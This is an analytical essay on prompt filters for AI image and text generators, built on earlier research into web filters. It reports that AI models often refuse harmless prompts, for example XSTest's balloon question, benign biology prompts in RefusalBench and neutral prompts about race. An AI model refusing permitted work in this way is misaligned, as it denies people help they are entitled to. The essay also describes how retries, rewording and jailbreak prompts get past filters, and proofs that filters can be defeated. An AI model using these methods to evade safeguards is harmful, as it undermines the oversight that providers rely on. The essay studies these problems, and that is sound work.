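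In their 2017 paper, Przybylski and Nash list self-censorship and wrongly blocked searches as possible drawbacks of filtering, and say they could not measure either. Measuring self-censorship would require records of what people searched for before and after they learned about the filter, including searches that no filter would block. A library system could post notices about its filter in a randomly chosen half of its branches, then compare searches about sexual health with searches about a topic such as gardening. If the notices reduced sexual health searches but did not change gardening searches, the size of the drop would show how much patrons were holding back.

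## Which lessons should carry over from pages to prompts

The web filter studies used different samples and standards, but six of their results should also hold for prompt filters, because each either recurs often across the studies or follows fairly directly from arithmetic. Each prediction below comes with a finding that would refute it.

1. Errors gather on subjects next to the banned one. A filter will wrongly block harmless prompts about health, sexuality, minorities, art and politics more often than harmless prompts about, say, bridges. Equal overblocking rates for the two groups would refute this. Testers should use only prompts that the provider's policy allows, because schools often chose to block sex education.
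2. Stricter settings add little blocking and much overblocking, as Richardson and colleagues found with health sites. The prediction fails if a stricter prompt filter cuts the underblocking rate by at least as many points as it adds to the overblocking rate.
3. Where forbidden prompts are rare, most blocks are wrong, as they were for nearly every filter Stark tested on random web pages. A random sample of blocked prompts from a general-purpose service, most of them rightly blocked, would count against this.
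4. Performance drops outside English, as it did in the NetProtect test. Testers could refute the prediction by translating one set of prompts and finding the same error rates in every language.
5. Determined users get through, so the burden falls on ordinary ones. This is wrong if people who keep trying rarely succeed, or if people with harmless requests lose little time or work to the filter.
6. Lists are secret, inconsistent and grow beyond their purpose. These are three claims, and each can fail separately. Providers could publish their lists, the lists could largely agree, or the entries could stay within the stated purpose.

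Prediction 3 has the firmest basis because it follows from the formula for the share of blocks that are wrong. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is forbidden and a filter catches 90% of those. For at least half its blocks to be right, it can block no more than 0.09% of harmless prompts. The prediction could still fail on a service where many people ask for forbidden material. Prediction 4 has a much weaker basis because it depends mainly on one European test. That test used different pages in each language, so differences between the pages may explain part of the gap between languages.

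Prediction 2 needs care because filters can be made stricter in two ways. A stricter web filter usually blocked more categories, and categories such as drugs or sex education contain little pornography, so adding them could not catch much more of it. Lengthening a prompt blocklist probably has a similar effect, since its writer will start with the most explicit words and move on to more ambiguous ones. A classifier scores each prompt and blocks those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more prompts that the classifier is less sure about, and a growing share of them will be harmless, but the first step down from a lax cut-off may still catch many forbidden prompts. The prediction should therefore hold best for filters that already catch most forbidden prompts, as the web filters did with pornography at their loosest setting.

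Heins and colleagues describe a case that supports predictions 1 and 6. In 2003 the International Broadcasting Bureau, an American government agency, set out to give people in China and Iran access to websites that their governments blocked. The service it used, from a company called Anonymizer, had its own pornography filter, whose trigger words included "ass", "breast", "hot", "teen" and "gay". The filter blocked the website of the American embassies, because "usembassy" contains "ass", and that of the Catholic diocese of Gaylord.

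Publishing a blocklist does not make it accurate. The Kansas library system built its own filter, KanGuard, from software with an open list, so administrators could more easily find and remove wrong entries. But KanGuard used essentially the same technology as the commercial products and could not avoid their errors.

The evidence for prediction 5 comes mostly from surveys, which show that many students get around filters but don't show what those students were looking for. In a case from Lynn Sutton's dissertation, a student writing about the American film rating system could not do her research on the school's filtered computers, although she accidentally reached a site offering pornographic films on them. She finished the paper on her computer at home, but a classmate without one might have had to change topics.

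### Where a prompt differs from a page

A filtering company can have someone rate a page before most visitors arrive, then use that rating for every later visitor. Ratings do go out of date. X-Stop blocked the chocolate maker Godiva, probably because the domain name had once belonged to a pornography site. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) compares an image generator to a search engine that makes its results instead of finding them. One of the datasets it describes holds 1.8 million different prompts, and the median user had entered 62. People could review the most common prompts in advance, but they could not review a new prompt in the few seconds before its author expects a picture.

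Prompt filters are therefore more like the software that web filter companies used to sort pages than like the companies' human-checked lists. In another part of the NetProtect project, three products that filtered by text missed about 40% of pornographic sites and had overblocking rates of 6% to 18%. Heins and colleagues caution that nobody knows which pages went into that test, and the software dates from 2001. Still, the result is a reason not to expect prompt filters to match the lists' lowest error rates.

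A prompt is an instruction, and because generators' output is partly random, the same prompt may produce a harmless picture on one attempt and a forbidden one on the next. If 3% of a prompt's pictures are forbidden, someone who generates 20 of them has a 46% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.97^20). Neither blocking nor allowing that prompt is plainly an error, so it has no obvious place in the four-cell table used to count mistakes. Testers have to decide whether to judge prompts by their wording or by their results, and two teams that choose differently will report different error rates for the same filter.

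*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seemingly innocent prompt that draws out a detailed recipe for a bomb. A prompt blocklist would miss it because it contains no forbidden wording. Web filters similarly missed pages of explicit photographs with no text. A prompt filter's underblocking rate should therefore be higher when testers count harmful results than when they count forbidden wording.

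Finally, a user can retry freely. A web filter normally returns the same result each time someone requests a page, but a prompt filter makes a new decision for each new prompt. If it missed 10% of forbidden prompts and its decisions were independent, a user who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, since a filter that detects a subject once is likely to detect it again.

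Retries also change the share of blocks that are wrong, so the result depends on what the researcher counts, as with the library logs. If 1,000 people each send one prompt and only one prompt is forbidden, a filter that catches 90% of forbidden prompts and overblocks 1% of harmless ones would be wrong in about 92% of its blocks. If the person who sent the forbidden prompt sent ten of them instead, that share would fall to about 53%, although the filter would still wrongly block ten people.

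### Advantages that web filter companies lacked

Web filter companies had to search for pages to rate and never saw most of the web, but the provider of a generative model receives every prompt, including those its filter allows. The provider could have people judge random samples of blocked and allowed prompts to estimate how often the filter is wrong in each direction in real use. Finnell could not do this in Tacoma because the library had logged only what the filter blocked.

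A provider can also review all the requests from one account, which may reveal a user who keeps retrying blocked prompts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, recommend borrowing this kind of monitoring from computer security, along with access controls, which limit what untrusted users and sources can make a system do. Monitoring could make retries less of a problem, but it might also deter lawful requests.

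Corrections can also be faster, because a provider that runs the filter on its own servers can change a list for everyone within hours. Wrong blocks at Vodafone commonly lasted for months. But someone has to notice the mistake first. Anonymizer's president offered to unblock harmless sites on request and said nobody had ever complained to the company about overbroad blocking.

The biggest change is in how well software interprets text. In 2001 Nunberg told the court in the library case that even the most sophisticated text classifiers, including those sold as artificial intelligence, could not take context into account. He concluded that filters could not get much better. Products of the time supported his view. Cyber Sentinel, for example, blocked a nudist site because the word "pornography" appeared in a statement that the site contained none.

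Language models can now tell a denial from an offer, so Nunberg's forecast was wrong. This should weaken prediction 1 for prompt filters that use a language model, but not for prompt blocklists. It may also weaken prediction 4, depending on how much of a filter's training was in languages other than English. Nunberg also objected that software cannot settle what counts as obscene when people disagree about it, and that objection still stands. A six-word prompt also gives even a good reader little context.

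Providers may not screen prompts with their most capable model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that most filters of this kind are much smaller than the models they protect, partly because a large filter would add delay and expense. The newest version of Meta's Llama Guard filter that they mention has about 12 billion parameters.

### Proofs about the hardest cases

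Two groups of computer scientists have argued that some limits will remain however good filters become. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish rules about wording, such as a ban on listed slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crime. Software can check a rule about wording by looking for the words. For rules about meaning, their argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs.

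The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. Acting as malware is one such property, and a prompt can contain a program, so no filter can judge every possible prompt correctly by its meaning. For prompts that contain programs, Glukhov and colleagues write, "the outcome can only be determined by running the model".

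The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real ones, though they add that checking what programs do is hard in practice too. The theorem also has little relevance to a request for a picture of a beach, which contains no program. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably. They also prove a separate result about output filters, assuming that the user can read something in an answer that the filter cannot. They say this result does not extend to prompt filters.

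One design described in the research could offer a guarantee by accepting only prompts and answers from a list approved in advance. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table. Web filters that allowed only pre-approved sites had the same drawback.

Ball and colleagues base their argument on computing time. They assume that the model gives harmful answers to some prompts, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect its weights. The filter must also let nearly all innocent prompts through, or it could succeed by blocking everything. Finally, they assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that one person can set quickly but nobody else can solve without a long computation.

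In the best-known example, the puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but anyone else is thought to need t squarings, one after another, so adding more computers does not help.

On these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that defeat every such filter. Telling the harmful prompts from the innocent ones takes more time than the filter has, but no more than the model has. The filter must therefore block both kinds at practically the same rate. If it blocks 1% of the innocent prompts, it catches only about 1% of these harmful ones.

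The researchers designed the model in the proof to fail in this way, and in 2025 they acknowledged that its behaviour might be contrived. They point out that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. In the 2026 version, they also argue that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it falls short. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on a filter without seeing inside the models. It is weaker for a company filtering its own model, because the company can inspect the weights and put more resources into the filter.

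Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. In the 2026 version, they add that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. The proof supports this for a filter that must withstand every possible prompt, but a filter can be useful without doing so.

Neither group's proofs give an error rate for ordinary use, which depends on how many forbidden prompts are of the hardest kind. If that share is s, and a filter misses 99% of the hardest prompts and 30% of the other forbidden ones, its underblocking rate is 0.99s + 0.3(1 − s). The rate is 30.07% if s is one in a thousand and 64.5% if s is a half. Even a very small s matters where one missed prompt could be disastrous, as with instructions for a weapon, but it matters much less for a filter meant to keep nudity out of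 most pictures. The proofs also do not show which harmless prompts a filter will block, so they do not help to test prediction 1.

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get answers that a model should refuse. An earlier version of Llama Guard let 34% through, and Google's ShieldGemma let 79% through. The theorem does not explain why ShieldGemma missed more than twice as many as Llama Guard. That version of Llama Guard, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models in the experiment, so its misses probably had more to do with its training than with the shortage of computing time in the proof.

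## Benchmark tests of prompt filters

Researchers now test prompt filters on benchmarks, which are chosen lists of prompts, often written by a language model. Government testers used chosen lists to test web filters in 2001, and benchmarks have the same strengths and weaknesses as those lists.

### A word list, a classifier and two image filters

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares four filters on the same 6,432 prompts for image generators. The team began with 12,251 prompts, some from earlier collections and some written with the help of the language model GPT-4o. They used language models to reword the prompts for clarity, removed near-duplicates, sorted the rest into 14 categories and kept only those that had made two image generators produce the intended risky content.

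The researchers gave these prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, with each filter in turn, and generated two images per prompt. A filter failed on a prompt if at least one image got through and an automated judge classified it as risky. The judge's classifications matched human labels about 92% of the time.

The first filter was a prompt blocklist. GPT-4o picked out the key words in each prompt, and for most categories the team listed the 20 or so most frequent. The team listed every name in the prompts for logos (440 entries), political figures (202) and cartoon characters (198). The second filter was a classifier trained to recognise text that is "not safe for work". The other two were output filters, one from the dataset publisher LAION that detects sexual images and one called Q16 that detects other offensive content.

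| Category | No filter | Word list | Prompt classifier | LAION image filter | Q16 image filter | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98% | 2% | 1% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Borderline pornography | 92% | 1% | 7% | 11% | 84% | 0% |
| Weapons and conflict | 85% | 22% | 11% | 82% | 37% | 18% |
| Blood | 68% | 12% | 26% | 67% | 18% | 11% |
| Terrifying content | 85% | 22% | 28% | 84% | 25% | 18% |
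| Other disturbing content | 79% | 29% | 39% | 79% | 37% | 26% |
| Drugs | 74% | 1% | 3% | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Illegal trade | 53% | 2% | 24% | 49% | 47% | 1% |
| Theft and robbery | 73% | 5% | 9% | 68% | 26% | 1% |
| Other illegal content | 64% | 28% | 28% | 63% | 46% | 11% |
| Logos | 74% | 2% | 63% | 74% | 72% | 2% |
| Cartoon characters | 83% | 3% | 59% | 82% | 79% | 3% |
| Political figures | 91% | 18% | 31% | 91% | 76% | 18% |
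| Political metaphor | 89% | 19% | 17% | 88% | 60% | 15% |
| Average | 79% | 12% | 25% | 66% | 51% | 9% |

The figures are the share of prompts that still produced a risky image. With the word list on, the average fell from 79% to 12%, so about 15% of the prompts that would have produced a risky image still did. This is the test's closest measure of an underblocking rate. The same calculation gives 31% for the prompt classifier, 65% for Q16 and 84% for LAION's filter, which caught most of the pornography and almost nothing else.

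Two of the classifier's published figures look like misprints. Its printed average is 17%, but its 14 results average 25%. Its weapons figure of 11% is lower than the 18% for all four filters together, which is impossible if any one of the four alone can block an image.

With all four filters running, 9% of the prompts still produced a risky image. If the filters had made their mistakes independently, about 2% would have, but the filters often missed the same prompts.

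Zhang and colleagues conclude that risky prompts are generally easier to detect than risky images. But their test favoured the word list, because they had taken its entries from the same prompts they tested it on. They had also had a language model reword the prompts and told it to emphasise each prompt's category. A list written in advance for other people's prompts would miss more. Even so, the result shows that people, or at least language models, use few words for some subjects. For blood and for drugs, a single keyword identified about 90% of the prompts.

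The test included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure the overblocking rate. The word list suggests that the rate would be high. Its entries include "cash", "store", "bag", "dirt", "smoke", "power" and "breast". They also include "Anna", "Alice" and "Edgar", because Disney characters have those names. A prompt for a picture of Anna carrying a bag out of a store would match three entries.

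The supplement to the paper also reports that the list detected 99.8% of the prompts about political figures. If so, hardly any of those prompts could have produced a risky image, yet 18% did in the main results. The two results may come from different versions of the list.

A classifier that seems to be the same one did much worse in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), which tested several off-the-shelf text filters on image prompts. Its accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 62% for OpenAI's moderation service and 55% for one from the Chinese company Aliyun. The harmful prompts came from I2P, an older collection. When Zhang and colleagues ran I2P prompts through eight image generators, only 32% of the images were risky, compared with 74% for their own prompts. A filter that allows many I2P prompts may therefore make fewer harmful mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

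### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Tests of over-refusal began with text models. *XSTest* (2023) used 250 handwritten questions that were safe but resembled unsafe ones. One version of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, and called such questions "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words.

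*OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to write 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. It also has a harder subset of about 1,000 of these prompts, and about 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything. The study tested 32 models.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to image generators in *OVERT*. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn harmless text questions into image requests, write other requests from scratch, and screen out any that were harmful. People checked samples and agreed with more than 92% of the "harmless" labels in every category. The team then kept only the 4,600 prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. Because of this selection, the refusal rates below are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

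For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues took 200 harmless prompts in each of nine categories and had Gemini write a harmful version of each. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts refused. DALL-E 3 appears twice because OpenAI offered it through a developers' interface (API) and on its website. On the website, the team tested 100 prompts of each kind per category.

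| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, website | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36 / 59 | 8 / 55 | 88 / 93 | 15 / 10 |
| Privacy of organisations | 18 / 33 | 22 / 77 | 91 / 94 | 3 / 5 |
| Copyright | 10 / 15 | 6 / 35 | 47 / 72 | 3 / 12 |
| Discrimination | 13 / 23 | 11 / 16 | 28 / 60 | 35 / 59 |
| Self-harm | 18 / 54 | 9 / 74 | 10 / 57 | 35 / 92 |
| Sexual content | 68 / 100 | 34 / 99 | 37 / 100 | 62 / 100 |
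| Illegal activities | 48 / 59 | 43 / 49 | 74 / 67 | 73 / 58 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 20 / 35 | 20 / 58 | 57 / 75 | 13 / 58 |
| Violence | 33 / 60 | 15 / 54 | 34 / 69 | 87 / 97 |
| Average | 29 / 49 | 19 / 57 | 52 / 76 | 36 / 55 |

A fifth system, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker, refused 2% of the harmless prompts and 3% of the harmful ones.

These results are for whole systems. Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3 check both prompts and images, and the test could not identify which check caused a refusal. FLUX1.1 Pro relies on an image checker that blacks out the picture, so its results are weak evidence about prompt filters.

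DALL-E 3's website and FLUX both refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. For example, both refused a request for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted one for a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same thing. With 100 prompts of each kind, the gap on DALL-E 3's website could be due to chance, but FLUX's gap of 14 percentage points probably isn't.

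All nine categories are sensitive, so the benchmark can't test prediction 1, that filters wrongly block harmless prompts near a banned subject more often than other harmless prompts. *SelfGuard* (2026) makes that comparison. It tests a detector for models that accept text and images together, using variations of 218 harmless requests. The detector wrongly flagged 18% of the requests (40 of 218) when they contained alarming words, and 4% when the words and the picture merely had little to do with each other. The older detectors in the test flagged between 45% and 82% of the requests with alarming words. Prediction 1 holds in this test even for the best filter, although newer filters seem to make this mistake less often.

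A sensitive subject does not always lead to over-refusal. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested about 20 text models on questions about military rules, including when a soldier may open fire and how to treat detainees. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The few refusals tended to involve the questions with the most at stake.

### Stricter systems

Prediction 2 was that stricter settings would raise the rate of wrong blocks by more percentage points than the rate of correct ones. DALL-E 3 comes close to a test of this, because Cheng and colleagues think its website used the same filters as the API with stricter policies. The website refused 33 points more of the harmless prompts and 19 points more of the harmful ones. The prediction held in eight of the nine categories, all except discrimination. For self-harm, the website refused slightly more harmless prompts but far fewer harmful ones,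 which stricter settings alone can't explain.

Systems that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation across all the systems was 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. But DALL-E 3's API did better than Imagen 3 on both measures, refusing more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, just as some web filters had lower rates of both errors than their competitors.

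Text models from 2026 show the same pattern more strongly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set covered one kind of protein-design work and varied mainly the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates for the harmless version ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6.

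Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Refusals in the middle group rose by about five percentage points, and those in the riskiest group could not rise because both models refused every prompt. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy in similar terms. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a filter around the model, though they could not separate the filter's effect from the model's own behavior. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the riskiest prompts and only 3% of the harmless ones, so a system can refuse most of the riskiest prompts without refusing many harmless ones.

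The evidence against prediction 2 comes from models that started out lax. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that open models refuse more requests when a blank picture accompanies the text. The picture adds no information, so it acts like a stricter setting. The study used 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from *OR-Bench*.

| Model | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image |
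|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |

Gemma's refusal rate rose by 16 points on harmful requests and 11 on harmless ones, while Kimi-VL's rose by 18 and 17. Both results go against Prediction 2. Qwen had already refused 90% of the harmful requests, and its refusal rate rose by 7 points on those and 34 on harmless ones. Prediction 2 therefore seems to hold for systems that already catch most harmful requests and to fail for the rest. This evidence comes mainly from whole systems, and testing a prompt filter alone at several cut-offs would be a better check.

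### Classifiers and their published error rates

*DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) includes a small check of that kind, which tested a general-purpose language classifier at two cut-offs on 600 prompts, a third of them harmful. The stricter cut-off raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 96% to 98% and lowered the share of flagged prompts that were harmful from 96% to 95%. It caught perhaps four more harmful prompts and blocked two more harmless ones. This result counts against prediction 2, but the numbers are so small that rounding could account for much of the difference.

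Their main product was a family of classifiers built specifically for image prompts, the smallest with 67 million parameters. Examples of forbidden prompts were hard to find in 2024, so the training data included insults from Wikipedia discussions, descriptions of sex and violence written for parents on the film database IMDb, and titles of gore videos.

Error rates varied widely between versions. On one test set, the medium-sized model wrongly blocked 24.5% of harmless prompts, or 4.5% when the team first stripped punctuation and capital letters. This cleaning raised the share of harmful prompts missed from 3.2% to 6.1%. On another test set, the same model with cleaned prompts blocked no harmless prompts but missed 20% of the harmful ones.

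A filter that blocks 4.5% of harmless prompts and misses 6.1% of harmful ones could be wrong in most of its blocks if harmful prompts are rare. On the test set, where roughly two prompts in five were harmful, about 6% of its blocks were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in a hundred on a real service is harmful. Out of 10,000 prompts, the filter would block 94 of the 100 harmful ones and about 446 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 83% of its 540 blocks would be wrong.

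If one prompt in a thousand were forbidden, which is also an illustrative figure, 98% of the filter's blocks would be wrong. Most of its blocks would be right only if more than about 4.6% of all prompts were forbidden. These figures don't confirm prediction 3, because none of the benchmarks measures how common forbidden prompts are on a real service.

Newer classifiers have lower overblocking rates on everyday text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, which judges a prompt by how a language model's internal state changes from layer to layer. In tests with four language models on seven sets of harmless prompts, HERALD wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of prompts. Programming and school mathematics problems lowered that average because HERALD flagged none of them. Reuters articles had the same effect in one of the European web filter tests. On Alpaca, a set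 of general instructions closer to what people ask a chatbot, HERALD flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%. At the illustrative base rate of one forbidden prompt in a hundred, slightly more than half its blocks would be wrong even if it flagged only 1.1% of harmless prompts and caught every forbidden one.

Some designs reword a prompt instead of refusing it. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues combined a word list with a comparison of meanings and a check for offensive combinations, such as pole dancing in a parliament. They also looked for prompts like "naked running is forbidden". A web filter would be wrong to block a page for that phrase, but an image generator may ignore "forbidden" and draw a naked runner.

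The system's accuracy depended on the language model it used. On 452 prompts written to test ambiguous intentions, it missed about a third of the problem prompts with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and no more than 2% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the acceptable prompts with either model. Zhao and colleagues built the test set themselves, so other people's prompts may be harder.

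When Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, refusals on DALL-E 3's website fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. If a system rewords prompts without telling users, they may get a picture of something else and never learn why.

### Social groups, languages and persistent users

Prompts that mention race or religion can fail even when they ask for nothing offensive. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 neutral scene descriptions based on recorded stereotypes but left out the stereotyped detail, then sent each one three times to several image generators. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the requests. The rate was 44% for prompts in the race category, 30% for religion and 19% for professions, which leaves no more than about 7% for the rest. One prompt that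 failed all three times was about Bangladesh's social environment toward women, and another was about a bartender who had just taken an order.

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on only 0.3% of the same requests, so the prompts could be drawn. This supports the part of prediction 1 about minorities, though Dai and colleagues could not see which control had stopped the images. They also report refusals by topic, not by group, so their results can't show whether a prompt about Persians fails more often than one about Norwegians. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of such a difference, in which Gemini refused to draw white people but accepted similar prompts about other groups.

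Prediction 4, that filters do worse outside English, is untested here because none of these experiments compared the same prompts in several languages. The nearest evidence is a finding by Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese more often than models from elsewhere do. That is a difference between companies, and possibly between the laws they work under, so it doesn't show that a filter becomes less accurate when the language changes.

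Zhang and colleagues found that people who deliberately disguise a forbidden request can often get it past both word lists and classifiers. This supports the half of prediction 5 about determined users. Testing the other half, that the burden falls on ordinary users, would require records of what people with harmless requests do after a refusal, which a benchmark doesn't contain.

The tests also bear on one part of prediction 6, since systems clearly respond differently to the same prompts. DALL-E 3 refused 8% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through its API and 88% on its website, although one company ran both. A tester who sees only the refusals can't find out whether the word lists behind them are secret or have grown beyond their purpose.

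## Prompt blocklists in deployed products

Error messages sometimes reveal which words are on a company's blocklist, which benchmarks can't do. Between 2022 and 2024, users and journalists worked out parts of several prompt blocklists by typing words into image generators and noting which words produced errors. They learned a good deal about the subjects the lists covered but almost nothing about how often the lists stopped ordinary users.

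### Words that image generators refused

The Chinese company Baidu released a demonstration of its image generator, ERNIE-ViLG, in late August 2022. Some prompts brought up the message "Sensitive words found. Please enter again." MIT Technology Review tested the demonstration for its article *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI*. The filter blocked the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive. "Democracy" and "government" worked alone, but "democracy Middle East" and "British government" did not, so the filter did more than look up single words. By 12 September, Baidu had changed the message to a vaguer one about content that broke "relevant rules", so users could no longer tell from it that a word list was responsible. Baidu had published no moderation policy and declined to comment.

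Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, discovered part of Midjourney's blocklist after it refused her request for a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. She looked for other banned words and sent them to MIT Technology Review. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) summarises the magazine's report, which described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory images. Two months later, The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) added "abortion", "condom" and "IUD" to the known entries. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also refused the reporter's request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse, though its message didn't identify a specific word.

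In some of these tests, a closely related word or phrase got through.

| Generator | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2022 | "British government" | "government" |
| Midjourney, February 2023 | "placenta", "cervix", "fallopian tubes" | "liver", "kidney" |
| Midjourney, April 2023 | "speculum" | "stethoscope" |

The Midjourney pairs support prediction 1, that wrongful blocks cluster on subjects closely related to the banned one. Like Edelman's list of web pages, they can't provide an overblocking rate, because the testers deliberately looked for failures. Some refusals were also correct, since Midjourney's rules prohibited images of "sexual organs", which covers "vulva" but not "placenta" or "IUD".

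Microsoft's best-known prompt blocks followed a complaint by one of its engineers, Shane Jones. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that Jones had written to American regulators and the company's board on 6 March. Jones said Microsoft's image generator made offensive and harmful pictures too easily. CNBC reported that the generator's output included demons and monsters alongside terms about abortion rights, and teenagers with assault rifles.

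The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that within two days Microsoft was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the three phrases and confirmed the blocks. Other problems that CNBC had raised, including violent car crash scenes, remained.

A web filter that blocked every page containing "pro choice" or "pro life" would plainly be wrong. Microsoft's block is harder to judge. It rejected prompts with acceptable wording, but it also spared users the disturbing pictures that the company's generator had been producing from some harmless phrases. Midjourney had a similar problem. When The Intercept tried medical prompts that Midjourney's list didn't cover, some of the images showed nudity and injuries.

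In both cases, the blocklist covered up a fault in the model, and someone with a legitimate request got nothing useful either way. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies "lock down the prompts" because that is the cheapest and quickest fix. He said the practice produced many errors of both kinds and made a scientific discussion of reproduction practically impossible.

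Midjourney's block on political names was more deliberate. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that the company had begun to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then running against each other for president. A ban on a name blocks obvious caricatures as well as fake photographs. In *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, an Associated Press story reprinted by Value the Markets, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, conceded that people determined to make deepfakes would find other tools that worked better.

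### What the companies disclose now

Holz told The Intercept in 2023 that he was testing a replacement for Midjourney's moderation system that would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words. It is unclear whether any entries from the old list are still in use. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* state that the company blocks some text and image inputs automatically, but not whether it uses a word list, a classifier or both. A September 2026 copy in the policy archive ConductAtlas contains the same rules on penalties, so the page is probably current.

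Other companies also still screen prompts:

- Google checks both prompts and images for its Imagen models, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. The categories it screens for include violence, sexual content and derogatory material, and developers can choose how aggressively to filter.
- Stability AI analyses prompts and generated images, then either blurs a flagged image or prevents its generation. Customers can ask to turn off the default safeguards and use their own.
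- OpenAI blocks ChatGPT prompts that could lead to output against its policies, and prompts that look like attempts to get round those policies.

These descriptions are too general to show how many harmless prompts the filters block. Stability AI and Midjourney both acknowledge false positives, but neither gives a rate. Stability AI says they "may occur occasionally", and Midjourney warns people who upload their own pictures to make videos that "seemingly innocent prompts may be blocked by our filters".

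OpenAI has published an accuracy figure that can't be converted into an error rate. In its report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on how online services moderate content, OpenAI announced a 42% improvement in the "area under precision recall curve" of its moderation model. Precision is one minus the share of blocks that are wrong, and recall is one minus the underblocking rate. The area under the curve summarizes both across all cut-offs and has a maximum of 1. If the 42% is a relative gain, an area of 0.5 would rise to 0.71, and an area of 0.7 to 0.99. OpenAI doesn't give the starting value or the error rates at the cut-off it uses.

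The same report is more informative about prediction 4, that filters do worse outside English. OpenAI acknowledges that its previous moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. It reports that the new model performs better in nine of those languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian, than the old one did in English. This supports the prediction for the older model and suggests that better training can narrow the gap. But OpenAI didn't compare those languages with English on the new model, so the report doesn't show that the gap has closed.

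Baidu's chatbot offers a weaker hint about language. In 2023, Hong Kong Free Press asked it in English about Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, whom Beijing opposed, and it credited her with "significant contributions to Taiwan's democratic development". This is a single answer from a chatbot, not an image generator, and any control that failed may have been in the model's training rather than in a prompt filter.

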